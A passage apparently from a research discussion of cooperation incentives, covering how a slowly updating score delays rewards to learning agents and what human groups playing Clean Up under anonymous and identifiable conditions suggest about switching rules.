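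A slow score also delays the reward for switching. If an agent's chance of receiving a favour rises in proportion to its score, using New once still earns 2.5 points in total, but only 0.25 points arrive in the next round, and it takes seven rounds for half of the total to arrive. Agents that learn by trial and error may not connect the reward with the action that earned it.

None of the studies reported here changed a scoring rule after behaviour had settled. The closest evidence comes from human groups playing Clean Up. Twelve groups played seven anonymous episodes and then seven identifiable ones, and the other twelve played in the reverse order. Earnings did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, so behaviour seems to have been fairly steady before each switch. Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that the order changed the effect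 of being identifiable. Making players identifiable apparently helped groups that were used to anonymity, and the benefit largely disappeared when identifiable groups became anonymous. But each condition lasted only about a quarter of an hour, and the artificial agents never switched between conditions.
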